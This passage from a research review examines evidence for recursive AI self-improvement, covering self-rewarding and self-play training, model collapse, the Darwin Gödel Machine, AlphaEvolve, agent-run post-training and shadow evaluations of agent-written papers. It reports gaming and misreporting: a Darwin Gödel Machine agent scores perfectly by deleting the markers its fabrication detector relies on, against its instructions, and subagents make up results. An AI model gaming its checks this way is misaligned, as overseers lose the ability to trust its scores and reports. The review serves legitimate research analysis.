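Most tasks have no answer key against which to score a model's output. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 write several answers to each request and score them itself, then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest. Over three rounds, both its answers and its judging improved, as a recursive loop requires. However, the evidence for better answers came from a benchmark in which another model picks the better answer. Such judges tend to favour long answers, and Llama 2's answers more than doubled in length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the method does poorly in mathematics, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

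*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that learns to write its own training material. SEAL reads a passage, writes a list of implications, trains on the list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. A further stage of training rewards lists that lead to correct answers. After two rounds of this stage, training on its own material improved SEAL's answers slightly more than training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL comes closer to recursion than STaR does, because a model that writes better training material should learn more from the next passage. But people wrote the questions used to score SEAL, and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that they also designed the template for its training material. SEAL also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

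### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both set and solve problems. They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward. For each problem, the model had to predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code in Python showed whether the solution was right.

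The model also earns a reward for setting a good problem. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, because it would learn nothing from it. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem that it solves one time in four earns 0.75.

The model practised only on programs, but its average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent. "Zero" means that the practice used no problems written by people, though the starting model had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

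Larger models gained more. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This doesn't show that gains compound, which would require a 7-billion-weight model to learn faster after it has improved. The stronger models did learn more from the same procedure, but they were also larger, and the loop does not make a model larger.

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, without using Python to check it. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, which should indicate a question at the edge of the Solver's ability. Huang and colleagues reported a gain of 6.49 points in mathematics for a model with 4 billion weights. Two later teams, using their own test settings, measured gains of at most about 4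 and 3 points.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who include two of R-Zero's creators, ran R-Zero for ten rounds. Its score peaked in the third round and ended 11.57 points below where it had started. They traced the decline to the questions R-Zero generated. In a sample, the share of questions that made sense and had an answer fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent by the fifth.

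R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which the Solver's answers partly agree, but ambiguous questions can produce partial agreement just as hard ones can. After filtering, fewer than 28 percent of the fifth-round questions were valid. To test whether bad questions caused harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and one with those questions repaired. The final scores were 46.5 percent and 49.9 percent, respectively.

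The questions also became repetitive. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the Challenger could generate questions that required the same calculation but were worded differently. Three types of question made up 59.5 percent of a fifth-round sample, and the filter for similar wording had split the most common type into 22 supposedly different groups.

Their replacement, R-Quest, first teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions. It also compares each new question with eight others and discards it if any of them poses essentially the same task. If 10 percent of the other questions are of the same type, a question is kept with probability 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. At 30 percent, this falls to 6 percent. R-Quest reached its best score in the tenth round. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples of valid and invalid questions, so R-Quest was not wholly self-taught.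 However, training on those examples alone raised the score by less than a point, so most of the gain came from the self-training loop.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluator instead. The system trains a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver, using pairs of answers ranked without the judge's opinion. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts should be better than one written in a single attempt.

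Chu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. The first held in 88 percent of comparisons at the start and about 66 percent later, as the tasks got harder. The second held in only 21 percent at first, then in 70 to 80 percent once the Solver could handle the parts. When Chu and colleagues froze the judge, the system kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. This matches the arithmetic above, in which a fixed check eventually has nothing left to reject. The judge, however, was an existing model that had already learned to predict people's preferences.

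| System | Starting model | Evaluator | Rounds | Score before and at best | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | The model itself | 3 | 10% (after round 1) to 20% of contests won against GPT-4 Turbo | Still rising when it ended |
| SEAL | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Questions about each passage | 2 | 39.7% to 47.0% on those questions | Ended after two rounds |
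| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Python | Continuous | 40.2% to 50.4%, code and mathematics | Still improving after 200 steps; the 3-billion version had flattened |
| R-Zero, as rerun by Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote | 10 | 46.2% to 49.1%, mathematics | Peaked in round 3, fell to 34.6% |
| R-Quest | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote, with checks on the questions | 10 | 46.2% to 51.9%, mathematics | Highest in round 10 |
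| J-Zero | Qwen3, 4 billion | A judge that also trains | 10 | 44.9% to 54.4%, tasks with checkable answers | Still rising in round 10 |

J-Zero trains its Solver for only 15 steps per round, so its ten rounds total 150 steps, fewer than the 200 after which Absolute Zero was still improving. All but one of these models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

The compounding claim requires gains that grow from one round to the next, and none of these teams reports them. *SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, finds that repetition "does not yet compound the initial gain". Its larger model scored 57.4, 58.0 and 58.4 percent after successive rounds, and its smaller one 43.7, 45.3 and 44.0. A measure of how varied the model's choices were fell from 0.34 to about 0.06, leaving a filter less to choose from. These were single runs, so they do not establish what caused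 the plateau.

*SCOPE* (2026) found that over three rounds, a model that invents its own tasks can do about as well on open-ended tasks such as writing as one trained on tasks people selected. Self-made tasks can therefore replace much human work, which supports the weak claim even where improvement does not accelerate.

### Which evaluators can support a loop

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can rely on them, starting with the most reliable.

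| Evaluator | Typical weakness |
|---|---|
| Formal checker, such as a proof checker | Covers few kinds of work |
| Running the code or its tests | Misses faults that the tests do not cover |
| Learned judge | Limited by its own competence, and a model can learn to exploit its errors |
| The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | Rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently |

Researchers keep using the least reliable evaluators because they apply to the widest range of tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between an evaluator's reliability and the improvement it supports is a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. R-Quest and J-Zero suggest that designers can get more from the evaluators in the lower rows by adding checks or training the judge.

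The approach in the bottom row has produced the clearest failures. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89 percent after two. Most of its first answers were right, so a review had more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. Developers have since trained models to check their work, so those figures are weak evidence about current models. But the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, found a similar lack of progress when models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. One outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

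Training on such judgements can make the errors permanent. If the reward depends on how confident a model is, the model receives the highest reward for its most confident mistakes and learns to repeat them. Training can also fail when the evaluator is reliable. Chen and colleagues report that a coding model trained on a correct pass-or-fail signal improved at first, but its performance then collapsed, at times almost to zero.

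### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, and trained the next model on that text without filtering it. They repeated this for several generations and the models got worse, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare words and ideas disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

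When each model trains only on the previous model's output, a rare phrase that one model never produces is lost to all later models. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round of training, performance declined much less.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that the result depends on throwing old data away. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new text to everything collected so far, including the original human text. Language models got worse in the first case but not in the second. In a simple statistical model, the error after n rounds of replacement is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is at most

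1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error. This sum never exceeds 1.65, so after 100 rounds the error has grown a hundredfold with replacement and by less than two-thirds with accumulation. The finding fits the theoretical limit of Zenil and colleagues, which also depends on how much outside data the loop keeps taking in.

Accumulation prevents the decline, but improving a model requires some way to select or correct its output, as in STaR. Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough.

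### New ability, or the same answers more often

The gains in these experiments are real, but they might come from either of two sources. Training might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might make the model more likely to give answers that it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at each problem and passes if at least one is correct. If it has a chance p of success on each attempt, its chance of passing is

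pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 10 to 90 percent but lowers its rate on problem B from 2 percent to zero.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model solves only one.

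Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Results were similar across six training algorithms.

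Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the score at every k. This helps developers of small models, but the strongest existing model has no stronger one to learn from.

In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged sound, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. Luck may therefore explain part of the effect in mathematics, but probably not all of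 it.

In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia argued that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. If that result holds for larger models, the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies only to particular training runs. Yue's team had left open whether more training would change the outcome.

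*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might get stuck. The usual algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If all of them fail, none is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. When a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail more than 99 percent of the time. The problems that most need a new approach therefore hardly affect the weights. A curriculum that leads up to them through easier problems could raise the success rate enough for learning to begin.

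The line between finding an answer more often and gaining a new ability is not sharp, especially when k, the number of attempts, is large. With enough attempts, a program that types at random would eventually produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaGo Zero's initial random network could in principle have played a perfect game, yet training clearly taught it something. A few hundred attempts are practical, though, so the original models' successes do show something about their ability.

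Finding the same answers more often may matter a great deal for research. If a project has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a million tries. At 95 percent a step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. A check after every step would help the weaker model a great deal, but research often lacks one. Pass@k on short problems does not measure reliability over many steps, or what a model could learn by acting, seeing the result and trying something else. Yue and colleagues suggest that current training may lack this kind of learning.

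## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite code and do AI research

An agent can improve by rewriting its harness while its model's weights stay the same. It can also do an AI researcher's job and write the code that trains another model.

Lenat's Eurisko, an early program that rewrote part of itself, could edit its own rules of thumb and gave each one a number for its worth. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game, though Lenat sorted through its ideas as it worked and gave himself 60 percent of the credit. One rule gained a high worth by finding valuable discoveries that other rules had made and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat responded by preventing Eurisko from editing part of the program, but Eurisko still ran out of useful new rules.

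### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Present-day agents start with a model that can already program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave such an agent its own source code to edit. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it relies on tests instead of proofs. The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for files, which could only display or overwrite a whole file at a time. Each round went like this:

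1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
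5. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it works at all, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. An agent's weight in the draw is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to build on the weaker agent. This branching lets the search go back to an old version when a promising line stops improving. The best agent's own ancestry included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

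After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had added tools to their own code for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage, and a procedure for trying a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as well as the leading commercial ones.

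Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, of which the first agent solved 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

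The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents still got better at repairing software, but the first agent did all the editing, so improved agents could not help produce the next ones. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and the full system gained 30, which suggests that a little over a third of the improvement came from having better editors. The full system also produced working agents more often, 51 percent of the time compared with 32.5 percent.

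This is some of the best evidence that improvements can feed into later ones, but the full system's SWE-bench result comes from a single two-week run, which cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each reduced version. The full system probably cost more partly because more of its agents worked and went on to the longer tests. Three runs on Polyglot, however, gave similar results, averaging 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

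The feedback was also narrower than the name suggests. The agents' skill affected how well they carried out an edit, but o1 decided what to edit, following human-written instructions. The models' weights never changed. Zhang and colleagues also did not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, because searching for better ones could take far more computing power. They assumed that an agent that gets better at repairing software also gets better at improving itself, since both are programming. That seems reasonable for step 3, but much less so for step 2.

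It is harder to tell how much of the gain was a one-time repair. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original harness, it solved only 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, no better than its predecessor. In the improved harness it solved 59.5 percent. The crude file tool had evidently been holding both models back, and a system can fix that kind of problem only once. The harness that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely helped stronger models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, which played no part in its evolution, so its improvements were not limited to SWE-bench tasks.

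### A perfect score from disabling the detector

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out the result of a test it had never run when it was given a very long text. The harness put markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool, and the evaluator detected invented results by looking for those markers in the model's own writing. An agent could score up to 2 points.

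One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem, after only two edits in its lineage. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the detector's code, which was hidden in this run.

Someone reading the edit can see at once that it is a cheat, but a system that adopted changes by score alone would have made this agent its new best version. The cheat resembles what Eurisko's credit-claiming rule did forty years earlier. In both cases a person noticed because the trick was simple and the code was short. Later rounds of a more capable system might produce tricks that are harder to recognise.

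### Editing the improvement procedure

Later systems change more of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, chooses which agents to build on by their descendants' scores as well as their own. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which judged an agent's promise mostly by its present ability. For example, if agent A solves 45 percent of the tasks and its descendants never pass 47, while agent B solves 40 percent and its descendants reach 55, B is the better ancestor despite its lower score. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey also describes, drops the separate rounds of evolution and builds new tools while working on a task.

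Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that makes the modifications, as the earlier Gödel Agent does. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), these systems have improved in several fields. This is a step towards open-ended self-improvement, but it does not show that the gains compound. The gains would compound only if the edited procedures kept finding improvements faster than the ones they replaced.

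Most systems that evolve programs still have a fixed outer layer. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) observes that people design the surrounding loop even when the search strategy evolves. They have good reason to, because a fixed evaluator lets them compare versions by the same standard.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced better agents for tests. AlphaEvolve has produced code that Google uses to build AI, which makes it the clearest case of an AI's output feeding back into AI development. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

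1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ideas.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The programs and their scores go into a database, from which the next prompts draw.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several results that Google put to use.

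- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up one important part of Gemini's software by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google included it in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU, after checking that the circuit still gave correct answers.

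The second result feeds back into AlphaEvolve, because Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, but the effect is small. By Amdahl's formula, a 23 percent speed-up that saves 1 percent of total training time must apply to only about 5 percent of the work. Even if AlphaEvolve made that part instantaneous, training would take only about 5 percent less time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, they improve by 1 percent about every three days. The new code also shortens training without making Gemini better at writing code, unless Google uses the saved computing time to train a stronger model. However, this is one improvement among many, and AlphaEvolve found it in days, where engineers would have needed weeks.

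AlphaEvolve can also discover things that experts had missed. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. One of its discoveries is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, from 1969, takes 49.

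A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google DeepMind's claims, from a page that also advertises AlphaEvolve to businesses. They support the weak claim well, but they don't show whether the gains compound. That would require figures on whether AlphaEvolve finds more with each new Gemini model, or whether the improvements are getting larger or smaller.

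People do more in this loop than the four steps suggest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. This takes little time for well-defined mathematical problems, and Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments within hours. Scientific problems can be much harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search itself ran without them, but it optimized for the criteria they had written down, so they often discovered a missing requirement only when the system returned a solution that scored well but was useless to them.

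### Training a larger model without people

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can usually score a program quickly. Training a language model of useful size takes days or weeks, so an agent trying to improve that training gets far fewer attempts. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at Amazon in which agents repeatedly tried to improve the *post-training* of a model with 30 billion weights from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and teaches it to reason or follow instructions. The goal was a high score in a public logic-puzzle competition with about 4,000 entries.

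People prepared a working setup, including the starting model, the training code and the tests, then did not intervene for four rounds. In each round, eight identical agents started from fresh copies of the setup. One retrained the model without changes, to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training examples. The agents wrote the code, ran the training and fixed what broke. A ninth agent then summarised the results, and a tenth planned the next round.

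Shi and colleagues had first tried a system closer to a human research team, in which specialised agents passed half-finished work to one another. It failed, partly because small differences accumulated unnoticed until nobody could tell which change had caused which result. In the version that worked, every recipe started from the same baseline, and agents knew only what was recorded about earlier rounds in the plan and in a list of discoveries and dead ends.

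The agents had two scores to go by, an internal test that they could run themselves and the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Setup prepared by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Basic training settings improved both scores |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Improvements added up, but chance differences began to matter |
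| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Internal score rose sharply, leaderboard barely moved |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Plan aimed at the leaderboard even if the internal score fell |

The final score of 0.86 put the model eighth at the beginning of June, when the best human entry had 0.87. Before the third round, equation puzzles had looked like the model's weak point, with an internal score stuck at about 0.65. In that round, the agents raised it as high as 0.82, but this barely improved the leaderboard score. When another agent gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading and told the next round's agents to accept a lower internal score if the leaderboard score might rise.

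Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than optimisation, because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. The agents did find the gap between the two scores, test its cause and work out a sensible response, which many human competitors fail to do. But the description is somewhat generous, because people had already told the planning agent, in instructions it could not edit, to give the leaderboard priority and to treat such a gap as a warning sign.

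The planning agent consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard was effectively part of the loop's evaluator. A score on puzzles that the loop had never used for feedback would be better evidence. The last gain of 0.01 could also be luck. The result comes from one campaign with one model. The same system has since post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion weights. Shi and colleagues had no human results to compare those models with, and they claim only that the process ran to the end.

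This result is useful evidence for the autonomous claim, because agents ran weeks of expensive training by themselves and came close to the best of a large field of people. It provides little evidence about compounding. The leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the agents were improving Nemotron, which was not one of the models doing the research, so its gains did not make the agents better researchers in the next round.

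### Other tasks that a program can score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list further cases in which agents have outperformed people on AI research tasks that are scored automatically. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over training methods and reported that its agents beat the human baseline. On a 2025 benchmark cited by Shi and colleagues, leading agents had struggled to reproduce even known improvements to the speedrun when given detailed hints. The two tests differ, but such a change within about a year is a good reason not to treat older failures as lasting limits.

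AI agents have also worked on a problem in AI safety research. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, someone will have to train a strong model using judgements from a weaker source. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, which is called *weak-to-strong* training. In 2026 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a group of agents work in parallel on better ways to do this, and reported that the agents made more progress than people had, though the comparison was limited. The problem is easy to give to agents because each method can be scored by how well the stronger model performs afterwards. However, a method that works with two known models might not work when nobody knows the right answers.

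### Research questions without an automatic score

Much of AI research has no such number, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on that part. The usual way is to send AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop, and a paper by another system, Zochi, got into a major conference with some human help. But Kirgis and colleagues saw a problem with this method, because reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran its selection twice with different committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

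They designed *shadow evaluations* instead. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot find the answer online or have seen it in training. The researchers who wrote the paper, who have spent months on the question, grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

The first paper, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how a language model's personas are structured and how far one can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal was a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data the model has learned to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, time on graphics processors, access to the open internet and several AI tools for reviewing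 drafts.

Both authors rejected the results. The personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewer of the personas paper thought the traits the agent studied looked hand-picked and called its methods "bizarre". In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both papers were hard to read and broke the conference's page limit.

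The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. The one fault they could not fix was in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those the authors had started with.

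The agents went wrong after their first ideas failed. The agent on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small or artificial tests, with more than a hundred hours left. It spent the rest of its time documenting a negative result. Neither agent started again from scratch, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

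The agents repeatedly had their drafts reviewed by their own reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but no longer interesting. The reviewer pointed out the main problems, but the agents could not use its criticism to make a better plan. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might be useful for training agents to do better research. They can't tell how good it is, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

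The agents showed little sign of cheating. They made ambitious claims at first but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried self-improvement on a small scale. They gave Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, the records of some trial runs and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a bad edit like this would have shown up in the next test, but here each test takes six days and requires an expert to read the resulting paper.

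### What two rejections can show

Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and agents that could answer 75 percent would do so about once in sixteen tries. The evidence is stronger than these odds suggest, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same faults recurred in other runs. They had appeared in two earlier trial runs, and they appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent found realistic data, which the first agent had mostly not used, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, largely on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

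The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. The core team says that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could affect a borderline grade, but probably not a 1 out of 6 for a paper whose conclusion does not follow from its experiments. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. The human authors had taken months, but more time might not have helped the agents, since neither of the first two used all the time it had.

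A more serious limit is that the main test did not use the strongest models. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the team could not use it, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra afterwards. The two rejections are good evidence about Opus 4.8 and fair evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but weak evidence about what an agent could do a year later, because agents improved so quickly at the speedrun.

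Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on research on open questions and how much on improving well-defined scores. If Genewein and colleagues are right that algorithms improve mostly through many small steps, agents that can only raise a score could take over much of the work. But if most of the gain comes from rare changes like the transformer, as Gundlach and colleagues found at large scale, those agents might improve the current design very efficiently and still fail to find the next one.

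### Where the score comes from

Across these experiments, agents did well when a program could score their work and badly when someone had to judge it. Nobody has tested this by varying the scoring alone. Tasks with automatic scores also tend to be narrower and quicker to repeat, and any of these differences could explain part of the result. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, an agent much like those in the shadow evaluations built and released an iPhone app, a task with no single number to maximise. But a crashing app gives its maker immediate feedback, which an unconvincing argument does not.

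Chen and colleagues split the difficulty of setting a research direction into checking whether a result is good and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators could make the checking easier, but they do not help with the choice.

The third round of A-Evolve-Training involves both. It was easily the most successful round of the campaign by the internal test, and without the leaderboard the agents would have had good reason to continue in the same direction. They changed course because a competition's organisers had already defined success and published a score for it, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to define success themselves.

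## What AI developers report from their own work

The largest trial of AI-assisted AI research is taking place inside the companies that build the leading models. Their researchers use agents every day and can use new models months before anyone else. Outsiders see only what the companies publish, which is mostly measures that are easy to count, such as lines of code or hours of agent work.

Early reports gave no figures. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, slowly (The Decoder, *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*). By 2026, developers were giving figures. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model M2.7 handled 30 to 50 percent of the workflow of one of its research teams, while people made the critical decisions (The Decoder, *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly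 helped develop itself*). In one experiment, M2.7 spent over 100 rounds changing code, testing it and keeping what worked, and raised a model's programming performance by 30 percent. MiniMax measured that gain on its own internal tests. Internal scores can rise without a similar gain on public tests, as in Amazon's A-Evolve-Training experiment, where an internal score rose sharply while the public leaderboard score barely changed.

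### Eight times as much code

Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The share measures who wrote the lines, not who decided what they should do. If an engineer explains a problem, rejects four attempts and accepts the fifth, every line still counts as Claude's. The share also rises when Claude writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. If a team keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand and Claude adds another 700, Claude's share is 87.5 percent.

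Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean that research output also rose eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher.

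A simple model shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

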